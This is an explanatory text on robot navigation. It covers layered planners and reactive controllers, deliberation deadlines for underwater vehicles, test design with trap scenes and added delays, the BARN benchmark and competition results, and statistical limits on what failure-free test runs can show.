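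The issue returned in 2026, when Waymo cars were involved in gridlock during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations. The mayor then asked for statewide standards for driverless cars during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

### A separate deadline for each loop

A single machine can overload its own planner if urgent decisions have to wait behind slow ones. An underwater survey robot has to consider the whole mission to choose which objectives it can complete and in what order. It may also have to switch on an instrument within about a second, a decision that hardly requires looking ahead. A planner that handled both decisions together would either switch on the instrument too late or not look far enough ahead to choose the objectives well.

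*A Deliberative Architecture for AUV Control* (McGann, Py and colleagues) divides the work of controlling an autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) among several control loops. The designer specifies which variables each loop handles, how far ahead it looks, and how quickly it must finish deliberating. The loops pass goals to one another and pass back observations of the current state.

For example, a designer might choose these settings:

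| Loop | Looks ahead | Must decide within |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | 8 hours | 60 seconds |
| Navigation | 10 minutes | 5 seconds |
| Instruments | 10 seconds | 1 second |

If each loop in this example waits for a decision from the one above, a new mission goal can take up to 66 seconds to affect an instrument. The instrument loop must therefore handle anything more urgent by itself. The mission loop must also send each goal at least 6 seconds before the instrument has to act, so that the lower loops have time to deliberate. If only one loop may command each variable, two loops can't send it contradictory commands.

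Later work on this approach separated deliberation from *synchronisation*, which brings each loop's record of the world up to date. Synchronisation takes far less computation than an open-ended search for a plan, so a slow loop can receive new observations while it is still deliberating and detect that its unfinished plan is stale before handing it down. Deployments in two real-world domains show that the design can run on real machines, but measuring how much dividing planning among loops helps would require a comparison with a single planner on the same missions.

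## Testing whether the layered controller meets its goal

After setting the rates and deciding which layer takes priority, a designer still has to test whether the finished machine does its job, because the remedies can interfere with one another. For example, making a reactive layer stop farther from obstacles may prevent collisions but leave the robot unable to follow its planner's route through a doorway.

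### Four ways a run can end

In a navigation test, each run has one of four outcomes:

- The robot arrives before a deadline.
- It collides with something.
- It gets stuck and never arrives.
- It arrives after the deadline.

*CeDR-Nav* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared its learned controller with an older one on 300 simulated obstacle courses.

| Controller | Arrived | Collided | Neither |
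|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 84.00% | 6.67% | 9.33% |
| New | 86.33% | 3.00% | 10.67% |

The success rates differ by so little that the gap could be due to chance. But the new controller had fewer than half as many collisions, and slightly more runs in which the robot neither arrived nor hit anything. In another test, the success rate rose from 73.6% to 96.8%, mainly because fewer runs exceeded the time limit.

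A time limit alone can't distinguish a stuck robot from a slow one. The tester can let each run continue to, say, three times the deadline and apply a progress monitor to the robot's true position. The log should also record the first sign of failure, because a stuck robot may collide with something while trying to free itself.

### Scenes that contain traps

The first test scenes should contain traps the designer has already calculated, such as the U-shaped wall, the flat wall and the doorway between two posts. Some runs should start deep inside each trap's basin of attraction, and others just inside and just outside its border. These scenes should also include situations the designer found with STPA. At least one scene should have no route to the goal, to check that the robot reports this instead of driving forever.

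Random scenes add arrangements that the designer didn't think of. Perille, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Metric Ground Navigation*, generated 300 of them for a benchmark called BARN:

1. Fill 15% to 30% of the cells in a 30-by-30 grid at random.
2. Fill every cell that has at least five filled neighbours out of eight, and empty every cell that has at most one. Repeat this step until it has run two, three or four times, which gathers scattered cells into clumps.
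3. Pick a random start on the left edge and a random goal on the right edge. Discard the scene if no route between them is wide enough for the robot.

This procedure isn't designed to produce traps. Perille and colleagues measured how winding each route is by dividing its length by the straight-line distance, and found an average ratio of 1.21 and a maximum of 1.71. The ratio for the U-shaped wall is 9.4/8, or about 1.18, so a scene can contain a serious trap even if its best route is straighter than the BARN average.

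Their difficulty ranking doesn't identify traps either. It uses the average travel time of two standard controllers, with a 30-second penalty for failing to reach the goal, so a scene can rank as difficult because the controllers were slow or because they got stuck. The tester has to run a purely reactive robot in every scene to find the ones with traps.

### Each layer alone, then both

The tester should run three versions of the system from the same starting points. In the first, the planner is off and the reactive layer heads for the final goal. In the second, the robot follows the planner's route without reacting to anything else. This version is best run in simulation or among soft obstacles. The third version uses both layers.

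Some test scenes should include obstacles that move or are missing from the map, because without them the planner alone may look as good as the layered controller. Other scenes should be easy, to check whether adding the planner helps there too. In Real-Time Reasoning Gym, it brought no benefit in the easy games.

| Reactive layer alone | Planner alone | Both | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
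| Stuck | Arrives | Arrives | The planner removes the trap |
| Stuck | Arrives | Stuck | The controller can't follow what the planner hands down |
| Arrives | Arrives | Stuck | The layers undo each other's work |
| Arrives | Collides | Collides | The planner overrides a necessary stop |
| Stuck | Stuck | Stuck | The planner's map or horizon is inadequate, or no route exists |

Using the same scenes for every version makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose the reactive layer and the combined system get different results in 10 of 100 scenes, and the combined system does better in 9 of them. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven in either direction would occur only about 2% of the time.

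BARN has been the basis of a yearly competition since 2022, but most entries already combine a route planner with a local controller, so it is hard to tell from the results what each layer contributes. The organisers report on each edition under the same main title, starting with *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2022).

The most relevant entry is the 2025 winner, from Michigan Technological University. According to Xiao and colleagues' report on that year, the team's reactive controller sometimes got trapped, swerved back and forth, or failed to stop. The team added a search that extends beyond the sensors' range, a filter that smooths the steering, and a rule for stopping and reversing. Because the team added all three, its win doesn't show how much the search helped.

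### Adding delay until performance breaks

Next, the tester delays each finished plan by a set time before it reaches the controller, and increases this delay until the results get worse. The planner keeps to its normal schedule.

Take the delivery robot that detects a blocked corridor 5 seconds before the last junction. Suppose its planner starts a new plan every 2 seconds, planning takes 2 seconds, and slowing for the turn takes half a second. In the worst case the robot needs 4.5 seconds, which leaves half a second to spare. If the blockage is equally likely to appear at any point in the planner's cycle, the robot should miss the junction this often:

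| Added delay (s) | Runs that miss the junction |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% |
| 1.0 | 25% |
| 1.5 | 50% |
| 2.0 | 75% |
| 2.5 | 100% |

If the robot starts missing the junction with only 0.1 seconds of added delay, some part of the loop is slower than the designer thought.

The tester should also record how the four outcomes change as plans are delayed. With longer delays, a well-designed robot starts to reach its goal late and may eventually get stuck. If it also collides more often, the reactive layer has been relying on the planner for safety. In the extreme version of this test, the tester switches the planner off in the middle of a run.

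These tests should run on the robot's own computer. The BARN Challenge rules set no specific limit on computation in simulation, which the organisers run on a server processor, but entries on the real robot must run on a much smaller Intel i3. In 2022, the University of Texas at Austin team tried to drive faster after completing its safe runs, and most of the fast runs ended in collisions. Xiao and colleagues name poor compensation for latency as one cause. Speed and delay both affected those runs, so separating their effects would require a test that changed only the delay.

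### How the BARN competition scores a run

Every team in the competition programs the same wheeled robot, a Clearpath Jackal with a lidar and a top speed of 2 metres per second. The simulated qualifying round uses 50 scenes that the teams have not seen, with ten runs in each. A run that ends in a collision or never reaches the goal scores 0. Otherwise the score is

OT / clip(AT, 2OT, 8OT),

where OT is the time the shortest route would take at top speed and AT is the actual time. The clip function raises AT to 2OT if it is shorter and lowers it to 8OT if it is longer. For a 6-metre route, OT is 3 seconds, so the robot scores 0.5 if it arrives within 6 seconds, 0.25 if it takes 12, and 0.125 if it takes 24 or more.

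An average score of 0.25 could come from a robot that always arrives in 12 seconds, or from one that arrives in 6 seconds half the time and crashes the other half. The weight given to speed can also change which team wins. In 2022, when the lower limit was 4OT instead of 2OT, Temple University's learned controller came first in simulation with 0.2415, ahead of Austin's 0.2310. Under the current formula, Austin leads Temple on the leaderboard by 0.4594 to 0.4039. Temple's robot presumably arrived more often but took longer.

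### Who won, and how entrants failed

In the finals, the real robot drives through three courses of cardboard boxes with only a few centimetres of clearance. Each team has five timed runs per course, and its best three count. Since 2025, most courses have also begun with a *cold trial*, a run before the team has tuned its software to that course. The last column of the table includes cold trials.

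| Year | First in simulation | First on the real robot | Winner's counted runs | All the winner's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Temple (learned) | Austin (classical) | 8 of 9 | – |
| 2023 | KU Leuven and Flanders Make (classical) | Same team | 9 of 9 | 12 of 15 |
| 2024 | KAIST (learned) | Same team | 6 of 9 | 10 of 15 |
| 2025 | FSMT, an individual entrant | Michigan Tech (classical) | 7 of 9 | 9 of 17 |
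| 2026 | Beijing Institute of Technology (classical) | Same team | 7 of 9 | 7 of 18 |

"Classical" here means without machine learning. The organisers made the courses harder over time, so the falling numbers aren't evidence that the robots got worse. Xiao and colleagues (2024) report that the 2024 courses had sharper turns and smaller gaps, and that KAIST's robot completed all ten runs on the first two courses but none on the third.

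The 2026 winner followed a route from a search program, chose its immediate direction from lidar readings, and had a safety layer that could block forward motion. It won with 7 counted runs to Ewha Womans University's 5, although each team completed 7 of its 18 runs. Ewha's count was lower because five of its successes were on one course, where only three could count. Wireless interference also kept the team from connecting to its robot for most of its session on the last course.

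In their report on 2026, Xiao and colleagues attribute the success of classical systems to qualities including robustness, verifiability and ease of tuning. Tuning clearly mattered, since only one of that year's 12 cold trials succeeded. But a delivery robot's owner can't retune it for every corridor, so the cold trials are a better guide to everyday use than the counted runs.

In the 2022 finals, most failures were collisions, but many robots got stuck repeating the same behaviour. They detected an obstacle, turned on the spot, backed up, drove forward and detected it again. The organisers also tried the dynamic window approach, a standard reactive method, below a route planner. It was relatively safe but often got stuck in narrow places.

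Changing a single setting can replace one kind of failure with another. In 2025, a team from the University of Virginia found that enlarging the obstacles on its map too little risked collisions, while enlarging them too much left the robot unable to move. The tables of physical results in the later reports mark every failed run with the same X, so readers can't count how many runs ended in a collision and how many ended with the robot stuck.

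Xiao and colleagues' 2023 report describes a robot from the company Inventec that used a learned controller and backed up along its recorded path when it predicted a collision. It came second in the competition finals, although it failed all five runs on the tightest course. The organisers think the recovery routine helped the learned controller cope with real surroundings that differed from its training.

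The competition now tests the local controller much more than the planner. One course in 2025 offered several routes, and robots that took one of them didn't see that another passage was a dead end. Some later turned back towards it and got stuck. The organisers considered this unfair and decided to build courses with only one route. The 2026 finals also had no moving obstacles. A designer who wants to test route choice or stale plans needs additional scenes.

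### What 300 clean runs can show

Suppose a robot completes 300 independent runs without getting stuck. If its true rate of getting stuck is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

If no robot gets stuck in 300 test runs, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the true rate of getting stuck is below about 1%. At just under that rate, a fleet would still have almost ten stuck robots in every 1,000 trips. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a stuck robot. If a robot gets stuck in one of the 300 runs, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

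Repeated runs in the same scene may not be independent. The BARN qualifying round has 500 runs, ten in each of 50 scenes. If all ten runs in a scene always end the same way, the tester has only 50 independent results. Fifty results without a failure support a failure rate below about 6%, compared with 0.6% for 500 independent runs without a failure. The tester also has to restart the count after changing the controller, preferably with new scenes, since the designer may have tuned the controller to the old ones.

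The limit applies only to scenes like those tested. The 2026 winner scored 0.4975 in simulation. No run can score more than 0.5, so it failed at most 2 of its 500 runs. It failed 11 of 18 runs on the real robot, where the courses were longer and tighter.

This calculation should exclude results from scenes with deliberate traps, because the designer chose those scenes for their difficulty. They show whether the robot can escape a known trap, but not how often it will meet one.

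### What a proof can add

A proof can cover every starting state in a region, including bands of states so narrow that 300 random runs would probably miss them. Many reactive layers follow a short formula, which makes them well suited to proof. Tests still have to check the assumptions behind the proof. For a safety filter, this includes measuring the longest stopping distance and the largest error in an obstacle's position.

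Proofs about planners usually cover less. An engineer can prove that a search program finds the shortest route on its map, but the proof doesn't show that the map matches the building or that the search will finish in time. Proofs about a learned planner are harder still, because it has no short formula and few people could define a good route precisely enough for every scene. Existing programs can verify some properties of small neural networks, but the computation grows quickly with the size of the network and the range of inputs.

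With the Simplex architecture, an engineer doesn't have to prove anything about the planner's choices, because the safety proof covers only the backup controller and the switching rule. But that proof doesn't show that the robot will reach its goal, so the engineer still needs the test runs to estimate how often it gets stuck.
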